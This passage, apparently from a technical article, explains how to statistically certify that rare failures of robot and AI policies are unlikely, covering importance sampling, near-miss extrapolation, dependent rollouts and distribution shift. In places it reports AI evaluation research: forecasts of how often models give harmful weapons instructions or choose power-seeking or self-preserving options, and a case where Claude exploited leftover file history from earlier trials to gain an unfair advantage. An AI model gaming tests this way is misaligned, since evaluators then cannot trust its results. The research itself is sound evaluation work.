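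Splitting can also miss failures that give no warning. Suppose that on one trip in 100,000, a sensor fault at the start sends the robot straight into someone, which raises the true p to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The later runs all continue from the first 1,000 trips, and there is a 99% chance that none of those trips has the fault. The estimate therefore stays close to 10⁻⁶ in about 99% of tests and jumps to about 0.001 in the other 1%. The estimate is unbiased, because its average over many tests is correct, but nearly every test underestimates p by a factor of about eleven.

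### Why an estimate is not a certificate

The sample variance doesn't reveal this kind of error, because it reflects only the failures that appeared in the sample. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an estimate can look precise while missing most of the failure probability.

Their example has one normally distributed disturbance and failures at both ends of its range. Suppose the disturbance is a side wind X with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot topples if X is at least 4 or at most −3.5. The true failure probability is about 0.00026. The testers know only about the failures at X ≥ 4, so they draw winds from a normal distribution centred on 4. With 10,000 rollouts, they get an estimate of about 0.00003, about one-eighth of the true probability, with an apparent standard error of 2%. A wind below −3.5 would have a weight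 in the billions, but the chance of drawing even one in the 10,000 rollouts is about three in ten billion.

Arief and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation with two failure regions. A cross-entropy method that used a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, though its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions worked well, but testers don't usually know how many failure regions there are. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that a sampler with light tails missed one of three failure regions, and recommends heavier tails.

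A known cap on the weights makes a finite-sample bound possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) draws each test condition from a distribution that favors dangerous conditions with probability α, and from the natural distribution otherwise. Every condition is sampled with at least 1 − α times its natural probability, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). The empirical Bernstein bound then applies to the weighted violations, with its last term multiplied by W.

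Because of that term, the bound requires many rollouts when there are no violations. The testers can also use a simpler bound, W times the Clopper-Pearson bound on the violation rate in the modified simulator. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, the two methods require the following numbers of rollouts without a violation.

| Dangerous share α | Largest weight W | Rollouts with W × Clopper-Pearson | Rollouts with empirical Bernstein |
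|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary testing) | 1 | 3.0 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 million | 9.6 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.0 million | 17.2 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 million | 86 million |

A better formula can't remove the 1/ε barrier. Probabilities add up to 1, so a simulator that makes some conditions more common must make others rarer. If the testers know nothing about where the failures are, the failures could all occur under the conditions made rarer. A clean record in the modified simulator would then require more rollouts than ordinary testing to certify the same bound.

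The method can save rollouts when a policy has failures that the testers know how to reproduce. A robot with p = 0.0009 needs about 600,000 ordinary trips for an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.001. If α is 0.1 and the dangerous distribution produces all of the robot's failures in their natural proportions, about 130,000 trips are enough. A badly chosen dangerous distribution makes the robot less likely to pass, but the certificate remains valid.

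Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range. With a million rollouts and δ = 10⁻⁶, they report a bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, compared with 0.0143 from the binomial formula. The true probability was about 0.0137, so failures were not very rare in this test.

Arief and colleagues instead obtain an upper bound by assuming that if a disturbance causes a failure, every more extreme disturbance does too. One safe rollout then rules out failure under all milder disturbances. They use this information and a neural network to construct a region that contains every failure, then estimate the region's probability with importance sampling. For a simulated car following another, they report that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, could assess whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, whereas ordinary simulation would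 take 3.7 months.

The assumption is reasonable for a car ahead that brakes harder and harder, but it may be wrong for pedestrians, since someone who crosses very fast may be gone before the robot arrives. The theorem gives only the rate at which the required number of runs grows as failures get rarer, so it doesn't provide a certificate at a chosen n.

### Learning where a policy fails

Cross-entropy methods and splitting need a measure of how close a rollout came to failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, knew only whether each rollout failed. After training on 300,000 episodes, one of their policies for keeping a simulated humanoid standing let it fall about once in 110,000 episodes, which gave them too few falls to learn from.

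They trained a neural network on episodes from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed much more often. The network learned to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many random starting positions and ran the final policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. They did the same for a policy that drove a simulated car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track.

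| Median episodes to find one failure | Random testing | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid.

They also used the predictor to estimate p, by choosing starting positions in proportion to their natural probability times the square root of the predicted failure probability. With a perfect predictor, this choice minimizes the variance of the estimate. To get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, the driving test needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid test needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These savings were much smaller than in the search, which can stop at one failure, because an accurate estimate has to include every common way of failing.

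Uesato and colleagues could check their humanoid estimates against 20 million ordinary episodes, which a developer who relies on the predictor won't have. If the final policy fails in ways that earlier versions did not, the predictor may miss those failures, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and using those results if several failures appear, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

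More recently, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied rare-event testing to complete driving systems. The tests take place in a simulated town where other drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. At each moment, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more common, while the other vehicles drive normally. It scores each manoeuvre by multiplying its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash with a typical human driver. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for the added dangerous manoeuvres.

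The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checks the simulator against Michigan crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real ones 3.00 times. Over about 3,500 laps, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

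Ordinary simulation would also easily detect a crash rate of one every 330 miles. A car close to the human rate, about one crash in 330,000 miles, would be a much harder test of the method. The program also looks for manoeuvres that would endanger a human driver, so it may not increase the frequency of failures specific to the software. It did expose one such fault, where the car got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path, and the developers fixed it. The crash rate doesn't account for perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles.

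In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a failure predictor mainly to choose training scenarios for robots. They train a specialist policy on the riskier scenarios and combine it with the original policy. This reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and manipulation tasks and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions. They give every scenario some chance of being selected so that importance weights can correct the estimates, but they warn that the weights can still become large.

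Similar methods work on language models, where the rare event is a certain kind of output. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of a model to produce the event more often, then use importance weights to estimate how often the original would produce it. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with retraining included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Yang and colleagues point out that one can't certify from the observed weights that the copy covers outputs it never produced.

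*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to splitting that does not need a second model. The method regularly moves more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

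### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers who see no failures can try to extrapolate from near misses. *Extreme-value theory* shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of many different distributions have one of three shapes. A common method sets a threshold and fits a curve to the outcomes beyond it. Given that an outcome passes the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than y is approximately

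(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Say the delivery robot makes 3,000 trips without a collision, but on 30 of them it comes within half a metre of someone. Let y be how far it comes inside the half-metre limit, and suppose contact corresponds to y = 7σ. The estimated collision probability is about 9 in a million if ξ is 0 and about 126 in a million if ξ is 0.2. If ξ is −0.2, the curve ends at 5σ, so the estimate is zero. With only 30 near misses, the standard error of ξ is nearly 0.2, so the data can hardly distinguish between these cases.

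Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of extrapolation to predict failures that appear only when a model receives many queries. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−b),

and fit A and b to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time n grows tenfold. The forecast for Q(10,000) is then 10^(−4.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

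In their main test, they generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives a specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a certificate with δ = 0.05 may be too low at most 5% of the time.

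They also tested whether different system prompts (the instructions that set up a model for a particular use) would make the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These questions may not reflect how the model behaves in open-ended conversations.

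The forecasts depend on the tail keeping the same shape beyond the sample. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always produces the harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase, so the fitted curve would almost certainly not reflect it. A service that receives a million queries would still have a 63% chance of encountering it. A binomial test of 1,000 queries with no failures would also miss the phrase, but its certificate, p ≤ 0.003, would still be true.

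Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples.

### What a search for failures proves

Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. Jones and colleagues note that optimising for failures can find cases too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common failures by searching in the wrong place.

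A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose a failure predictor picks the riskiest-looking of 1,000 random street situations, the robot handles it safely, and this happens 3,000 times in a row. This doesn't establish even p ≤ 0.001, because the predictor might wrongly rank every foggy street as safe. The search would then never test the robot in fog, even if the robot hits someone on every foggy trip.

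The binomial bound is valid if each search independently finds a failure with probability at least p. Testers must justify this from what they know about the search, because they can't infer it from a record without failures. A weaker condition gives a looser bound. If the search gives every situation at least a tenth of its natural probability, no importance weight exceeds 10, and 3,000 clean rollouts give p ≤ 0.01.

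Under other assumptions, a search that finds no failures can also support a confidence level. Before their crash-rate test, Liu and colleagues run a driving test of deliberately difficult situations, such as a car cutting in. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and calculate a confidence level from how well the cases cover the range of possibilities. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of this test. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases they ran on a physical track. Ten passes on situations drawn at random from traffic would give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure probability, but these cases weren't drawn that way, so even that bound doesn't apply.

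A developer can avoid the problem by reserving some rollouts for a fresh test of the final policy. With 10,000 rollouts, she could use 7,000 to find and fix failures, and the remaining 3,000 would be enough to certify p ≤ 0.001 if none of them failed.

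## When do rollouts fail to be independent?

Suppose the delivery robot makes all 3,000 of its test trips on one day. One day in 50 has black ice, and on those days the robot hits someone on 10% of trips. On other days it never hits anyone. Overall, its violation probability is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, twice the tolerance. If each trip were on a separate, randomly chosen day, the robot would complete 3,000 clean trips only 0.25% of the time. But all the test trips have the same weather, so 98% of the time the robot gets a clean record and a false certificate that p ≤ 0.001, even though the certificate's error rate was supposed to be 5%.

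### What independence demands

The binomial formula multiplies the probabilities of separate rollouts, which is correct only if knowing how one rollout ended would not change the probabilities for another. Vincent and colleagues add that conditions must not shift between rollouts, as they do when the sun sets during a test and changes the lighting.

Only whole episodes need to be independent of each other. Steps within an episode can depend on each other without invalidating the certificate, because each episode counts as a single yes-or-no result.

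Testers therefore need to know where one episode ends and the next begins. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an expert who tries a hundred attacks on an AI model and bases each one on the last response. Together, the hundred attacks make up a single trial. An independent repeat needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first trial.

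Factory work has the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that do one job after another without a reset, so a badly placed part can get in the way of the next job. It recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between jobs. If a run is an eight-hour shift, certifying a tolerance of one in a thousand takes 2,995 shifts without a violation, and the certificate bounds the probability that a shift contains a violation.

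### How tests break the assumption

Resets are often incomplete. Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that leftover files, cached data and limited computer memory can make several trials fail together. Leftovers can also help an agent, and in some internal tests Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of file changes from earlier trials.

The policy itself can also carry memory between rollouts. If the delivery robot updates its map after every trip, its later trips may be safer than its first, and a new robot with an empty map won't match the test record.

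Real hardware never returns to exactly the same state. *CLIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes policies for humanoid robots, notes that wear and small changes in lighting or object placement can make a task considerably harder or easier. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials did worse from the same starting positions after someone reorganised the lab.

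*CLIFT* controls some of this variation by using the same starting layouts for every policy. That makes comparisons fairer, but the results then describe those layouts only. Unequal risks are not a problem in themselves. If the episodes are independent but have violation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ with average p̄, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ,

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The usual bound for a clean record therefore still holds for the average risk over the layouts tested.

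Testers comparing policies often run every policy once in a sampled environment before moving to the next. This makes the records of different policies dependent on each other, although the trials within each policy's record can still be independent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes how to remove this dependence by picking one policy at random for each starting condition and ignoring the other policies' results.

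Rollouts in a simulator may fail to be independent because testers reuse a random seed. If the policy is deterministic, the second rollout from a seed is a copy of the first. If 3,000 rollouts from 100 seeds contain no violations, they support an upper bound of about 3% on the violation probability, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent rollouts would give.

Trips made by a fleet on the same day are also not independent. A hundred robots can make 3,000 trips in a day, but they all drive in that day's weather, and a faulty software update reaches all of them at once. Adding robots increases the number of trips but not the number of days sampled.

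### Ten tasks, ten thousand rollouts

Suppose the testers choose ten neighbourhoods at random and run 1,000 trips in each. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two trips in the same neighbourhood. With m trips per neighbourhood, the number of violations in one neighbourhood has variance

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p),

where the second term comes from the pairs of trips. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent trips. Statisticians call that factor the *design effect*, and *GYROval* (2026) credits it to Kish, who worked on survey sampling. Dividing the number of trips by it gives the *effective sample size*. For ρ = 0.1,

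n_eff = 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 99.

Adding more trips in the same ten neighbourhoods could never raise the effective sample size above 100, but spreading the 10,000 trips over 100 neighbourhoods would raise it to about 917.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, likewise advise testers with a fixed budget to use as many tasks as possible. In their example, where the variance between tasks is about five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They also tested two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and difficulty level. At those values, the 10,000 rollouts would be equivalent to between 33 and 13 independent ones. However, they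 measured correct answers, and the correlation for rare violations could be quite different.

The effective sample size is a guide to variance, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula. If all 10,000 trips are clean, entering the effective sample size of 99 gives a 95% bound of 3.0%. Consider a policy with ρ = 0.1 that is safe in 76% of neighbourhoods and has violations on 12.8% of trips in the rest. Its overall violation probability, p = 3.1%, exceeds the bound, but it produces a clean record 6.4% of the time, more than the 5% allowed.

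A bigger problem is that the testers don't know ρ, and they can't estimate it from a clean record, which has no variation. If the neighbourhood alone decides whether a trip is a violation, ρ is 1, the 10,000 trips count as only ten independent trips, and the bound is 26%.

Kaur suggests a *beta-binomial* model, which assumes that the violation probabilities of the neighbourhoods follow a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.1, this model gives a bound of about 0.7% for the clean record. But if the neighbourhoods are of two kinds, as in the last example, a policy with ρ = 0.1 and p = 1% produces a clean record 38% of the time. The 0.7% bound therefore depends on the assumption of a beta distribution.

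*Clustered standard errors*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions, estimate the dependence within groups from the data. If results within a group always agree, each group counts as one observation. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8–12%. If no violations are observed, the estimated standard error is zero, as with the Wald interval.

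Bowyer and colleagues compared several intervals on clustered questions. The Clopper-Pearson interval missed its stated coverage, and only a Bayesian interval that explicitly modeled the clusters achieved its stated coverage at every sample size.

### A certificate in two layers

Schnitzer and colleagues avoid having to know ρ by asking a different question, which is how often a new task will be one where the policy does badly. Their theorem is about performance in general. For violations, let p_M be the violation probability in task M, and let r be the highest value the owner will accept in any one task. The testers draw N tasks at random and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each one with error rate β. Let k be the number of tasks whose bound is above r. For a whole number K between 0 and N − k, solve

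[1 − B(N − k − K; N − k, β)] + B(N − K; N, U) = δ/(N + 1)

for U, where B is the binomial probability from earlier sections. Then, with confidence 1−δ,

Pr(p_M > r) ≤ U for a new task M.

The equation divides the error budget between the two layers. The bracket is the chance that fewer than K of the N − k acceptable-looking bounds are true. The second term is the chance of drawing at most N − K bad tasks if the true share of bad tasks is U. Dividing by N + 1 corrects for letting the testers try every K and keep the smallest U. If β is too large, the bracket uses up the whole budget and the bound is vacuous. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a β of about δ/N.

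In their grid world, an agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges, and the slipperiness varies from task to task. They used 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, β = 0.0001 and an overall error rate of δ = 0.01. If none of the 200,000 rollouts violated, the bound for each task would be 0.92%. With r set to 0.92%, the best choice is K = 198, which gives U of about 7%. The owner could then say, with 99% confidence, that p_M is at most 0.92% in at least 93% of tasks. Treating the rollouts as independent would give p ≤ 0.0023%, which the data don't justify.

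If the owner fixes r in advance, a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. A bad task gets a bound of r or less with probability at most β. So if s is the share of bad tasks, each sampled task adds to k with probability at least s(1 − β). The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for k out of N is then also an upper bound on s(1 − β), and dividing it by 1 − β gives an upper bound on s. With k = 0 and the same settings, that bound is 2.3% instead of 7%.

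Schnitzer and colleagues also tested their method on two simulated runners whose mass and size varied, and on a robot that had to visit coloured zones in a given order. They repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the average certificate with results from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certified safety levels never exceeded the measured ones and were close to them, especially for very safe policies. The evidence for the 1% error rate is the proof, because ten repetitions are too few to confirm it.

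### One rollout per task

The two-layer certificate suits an owner who will run the robot for months in a new neighbourhood. Someone who meets the robot once cares about p, the chance that a single trip in a randomly chosen neighbourhood is a violation. A new task is either bad, with probability at most U, or has a violation probability of at most r, so p ≤ U + r. In the grid-world example, this bound is about 8%.

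The testers can do better by keeping one rollout per task and discarding the other 199,800. They then have 200 independent draws of a task and a rollout together, and observing no violations in them gives p ≤ 2.3% at 99% confidence. A second rollout in the same task would share that task's difficulties, so the binomial formula would no longer apply.

The other rollouts still have some use. The share of rollouts with violations in each task lies between 0 and 1, and these shares are independent across tasks with mean p, so bounds for graded scores apply to the 200 shares. These bounds can't improve on 2.3% if there are no violations, but if there are a few, the shares are less noisy than single rollouts.

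### Exchangeable episodes

Episodes are *exchangeable* if reordering them would not change the probability of any record. I.i.d. episodes are exchangeable, and so are trips that all share one day's weather. Wear breaks exchangeability because it makes later trips riskier than earlier ones.

*Conformal prediction*, which roboticists have applied to both perception and policies, needs only exchangeability. Suppose the testers record a cost for each of n trips, and the next trip is exchangeable with them. It is as likely to have the highest cost as any other trip, so

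Pr(Cₙ₊₁ > largest of C₁, …, Cₙ) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

Similarly, the chance that n trips are all clean and the next one has a violation is at most 1/(n + 1), or one in 3,001 for 3,000 trips.

This guarantee has no separate δ. Its probability covers the test and the next trip together, so it doesn't limit the risk of the next trip given a particular test record. Suppose the testers shuffle 3,001 street situations, exactly one of which causes a collision, and run them in the shuffled order. The collision has a 1 in 3,001 chance of coming last. The guarantee holds even though, after 3,000 clean trips, the next is certain to be a collision.

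If an exchangeable sequence could continue forever, then by *de Finetti's theorem* the episodes behave as if one violation probability were drawn at random for the whole sequence and the episodes were independent given that probability. The Clopper-Pearson bound is a valid certificate for the drawn probability. In the black-ice example, this is the robot's violation probability on the day of the test. Likewise, rollouts on one robot certify only that robot, including any defects it has, and not the next one off the production line.

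### When each episode's risk depends on the past

If the robot wears out or learns, even exchangeability fails. Let pₜ now be the probability that episode t is a violation, given everything that happened before it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct bounds on the average of these risks so far,

(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n,

without assuming that the episodes are independent or have the same risk. They use *martingales*, which are running totals whose expected change is zero at every step, whatever has happened before. The number of violations minus the sum of the pₜ is one example.

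For a clean record, the betting game from the section on sample sizes gives a short proof. A gambler starts with £1. A safe episode multiplies the money by e^(pₜ), and a violation wipes it out. The expected multiple is (1 − pₜ)e^(pₜ), which is never more than 1. The testers can't work out how much money the gambler has, because they don't know the pₜ. But by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ pounds is at most δ. After n clean episodes the gambler has e^(p₁ + … + pₙ) pounds, so with confidence 1−δ,

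(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n < ln(1/δ)/n.

This is again the rule of three, but it doesn't require independence, and it holds after every episode until the first violation. A gambler who still has money after a violation can keep betting. One such bet gives a 95% bound of about 1.58(3 + k)/n after k violations in n episodes. For 3,000 trips, the bound is about 0.0016 with no violations and 0.0021 with one.

Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a closed-form bound for any score between 0 and 1 whose mean may drift. In their experiments, it was tighter than any other such bound they had found, up to about a million observations.

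These bounds certify the robot's average risk during the test. In the black-ice example, the chance of a clean record is 0.98, the product of all the terms 1 − pₜ. The pₜ therefore add up to about 0.02 over 3,000 trips, an average of about seven in a million. The bound of 0.001 on past risk holds, although the risk on a randomly chosen day is 0.002.

The next episode can have any level of risk, whatever the average risk of past episodes. If a robot's brakes work perfectly for exactly 3,000 trips and then fail, its average risk over those trips is zero, but trip 3,001 may be certain to end in a collision. To bound the next trip's risk using the past average, the owner needs an assumption about how risk changes. For example, if risk never rises from one trip to the next, the next trip's risk is at most the past average. That assumption might be reasonable for a robot that is still improving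 its map, but not for one with worn brakes.

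## What remains of a certificate when the environment or the policy changes?

A certificate covers new trips from the same distribution as the test trips. The delivery robot's owner usually cares about trips from a different distribution, such as those next winter, in another city, or under a retrained policy. A weaker certificate still holds for these if she can bound how far the distribution of trips has shifted.

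### Adding the shift to the bound

Let P be the distribution of test episodes and Q the distribution of episodes in deployment. Their *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

A violation is one of these events, so

p_deploy ≤ p_test + TV(P, Q).

If U is a certificate for the test distribution, U + TV(P, Q) is therefore a certificate for deployment, with the same confidence.

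Suppose the robot passes its test with 2,995 clean trips, and then the city opens an underpass that one trip in a thousand goes through. If the robot always hits someone there, this shift of 0.001 in the distribution of trips adds 0.001 to p, which is the whole tolerance. An owner who knows that the distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.0005 can still certify p ≤ 0.001, but she needs 5,990 clean trips. If she knows only that the distance is at most 0.001, no number of test trips is enough to certify that bound.

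This bound assumes the worst case, in which all the shifted probability falls on trips with a violation. If all the trips move from the morning to the afternoon, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, although the robot may be just as safe as before.

Vincent and colleagues measure only harmful changes. They compare the share of episodes below each cost level in the simulator and in reality, and define the distance as the largest drop from simulator to reality. For yes-or-no violations, this is the rise in the violation probability p. If the rise is at most Δ, then U + Δ is a valid certificate.

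Ignoring the shift lowers the testers' confidence in the certificate. A robot might have a violation probability p of 0.0001 in the simulator and 0.0011 on the street. It would complete 3,000 simulated trips without a violation 74% of the time, and each time the certificate p ≤ 0.001 would be false on the street. The confidence therefore drops from 95% to 26%. If the robot never failed in the simulator but still had p = 0.0011 on the street, it would get a false certificate every time.

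The same allowance, Δ, works for costs. To find a cost that at most a fraction ε of real trips exceed, the testers find one that at most a fraction ε − Δ of simulated trips exceed. To bound the mean cost, they move an extra share Δ of the weight onto the highest possible cost.

Vincent and colleagues checked these formulas by changing the spread of the robots' starting positions. For the Ant, the widened bounds kept their stated confidence whenever the failure probability rose by no more than Δ. For the Half Cheetah, the confidence never fell below the predicted level, but the prediction was too pessimistic when the real spread was smaller than the simulated one. The smaller spread made the robot's task easier, but the formula still lowered the predicted confidence.

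A loose bound such as Hoeffding's gives some accidental protection against a shift. Vincent and colleagues advise against relying on this and recommend a tight bound with an explicit allowance for the shift.

### Other descriptions of a shift

An *ambiguity set* contains every deployment distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution, and the certificate must hold for all of them. The choice of distance matters a great deal for rare events.

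One choice is to bound the relative entropy KL(Q‖P) by κ. The relative entropy between the two violation probabilities is then also at most κ, because sorting episodes into "safe" and "violation" cannot increase it. With U = 0.001 and κ = 0.001, this gives p ≤ 0.0027 in deployment. Converting κ into a total variation distance with Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound, p ≤ 0.023. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite if deployment includes anything that was impossible in testing, so no finite κ covers the new underpass.

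The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let the outcome be the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian, and let w be the distance between its distributions in testing and deployment. For any margin m,

Pr_deploy(gap = 0) ≤ Pr_test(gap ≤ m) + w/m,

since a collision in deployment corresponds either to a test trip with a gap of at most m or to an outcome that moved by more than m. With a margin of 10 cm, keeping the last term to 0.0005 requires an average movement of at most 0.05 mm, which nobody could promise for a street. A limit on every single trip is far more useful. If no gap shrinks by more than 10 cm, the testers can count each test trip that comes within 10 cm of someone as a violation, and they don't need the last term.

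When the testers know exactly what has changed, they can reweight the test data. Suppose it rains on 10% of test trips and will rain on 30% of trips in a new city, and nothing else differs. The testers keep all the rainy trips and a random 7 in 27 of the dry ones. About 1,000 of 3,000 clean trips remain, with the new city's mix of weather, so the bound is about 0.003.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first approach requires the owner to know the ambiguity set exactly, and that reweighting usually relies on estimated probability ratios, which can weaken the guarantee.

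### What can justify the size of the shift?

Simulated trips don't measure how far the simulator is from reality, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing Δ may be hard. Real trips give the most direct evidence, but collecting enough of them makes the simulator almost redundant. Showing that the real violation probability exceeds the simulated one by at most 0.0005 takes about 6,000 real trips without a violation, while about 3,000 would certify p ≤ 0.001 without any simulation.

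Evidence about situations is safer to collect than evidence about violations, because the robot does not have to operate near real pedestrians. Suppose human couriers walk the new city's delivery routes with cameras, and the engineers find no situation in 7,376 recorded trips that the simulator leaves out. Then, with 97.5% confidence, the probability that a trip includes such a situation is at most 0.0005. If the robot also completes 7,376 simulated trips without a violation, its violation probability in simulation is at most 0.0005 with the same confidence. By the union bound, p ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence.

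This argument assumes that the simulator reproduces the familiar situations accurately and in the right proportions, and that people treat a robot as they treat a courier. Either assumption could be wrong. The engineers also have to define "a situation the simulator leaves out" before they watch the recordings.

### A retrained policy is a new policy

Retraining changes the distribution of episodes even if the city stays the same. Suppose that in every situation, the new policy's action probabilities are within total variation distance η of the old policy's. We can then simulate both policies with shared random numbers, so that as long as they have agreed so far, they choose the same next action with probability at least 1 − η. The chance that they differ anywhere in T steps is at most Tη, and so

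p_new ≤ p_old + Tη.

*Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization* (2024) proves a similar bound on the distance between state distributions, which grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

For T = 100 and η = 0.0001, the distributions of the two policies' episodes can differ by 0.01, ten times the tolerance. On a trip with 12,000 steps, η would have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to add no more than 0.0005. The bound is usually vacuous for deterministic policies. For example, if retraining changes every steering angle by a hundredth of a degree, the two policies never choose the same action, so η is 1.

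Making a policy more cautious can even make it dangerous. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study controllers that add a safety margin based on errors in a model of the robot. In one example, the real system responds to the controls in the opposite direction from the model. The old policy happened to steer away from danger, so it had no violations. The new controller bases its margin on the old policy's trips and applies a stronger input, which pushes the system away from danger in the model but towards it in reality.

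The margin determines the controller, and the controller determines which errors the margin must cover, so neither can be chosen first. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore update in stages. They calculate how much the model error could grow after a given change, choose a margin that covers the growth, and then collect new trips under the updated controller.

Adding a safety filter to a certified policy also creates a new policy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests the combined system on fresh trajectories, which gives the same beta distribution as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

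### An error budget for endless updates

A developer who releases a new policy every month needs a fresh test each time. Halving the error rate at each attempt, as in the section on selection, soon becomes expensive. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest giving attempt k the error rate

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these rates add up to δ over an unlimited series. At a tolerance of 0.001 and 95% overall confidence, the numbers of clean trips are as follows.

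| Attempt | Halving the error rate | Using δ/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 7,700 |
| 100 | 72,000 | 12,200 |
| 1,000 | 696,000 | 16,800 |

The attempts don't have to be independent, so the developer can use the results of one test to design the next policy. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up their share of the budget, and restarting the software must not reset the count. Wu and colleagues add that a self-modifying system must not be able to rewrite the test, the test data or the record of the budget.

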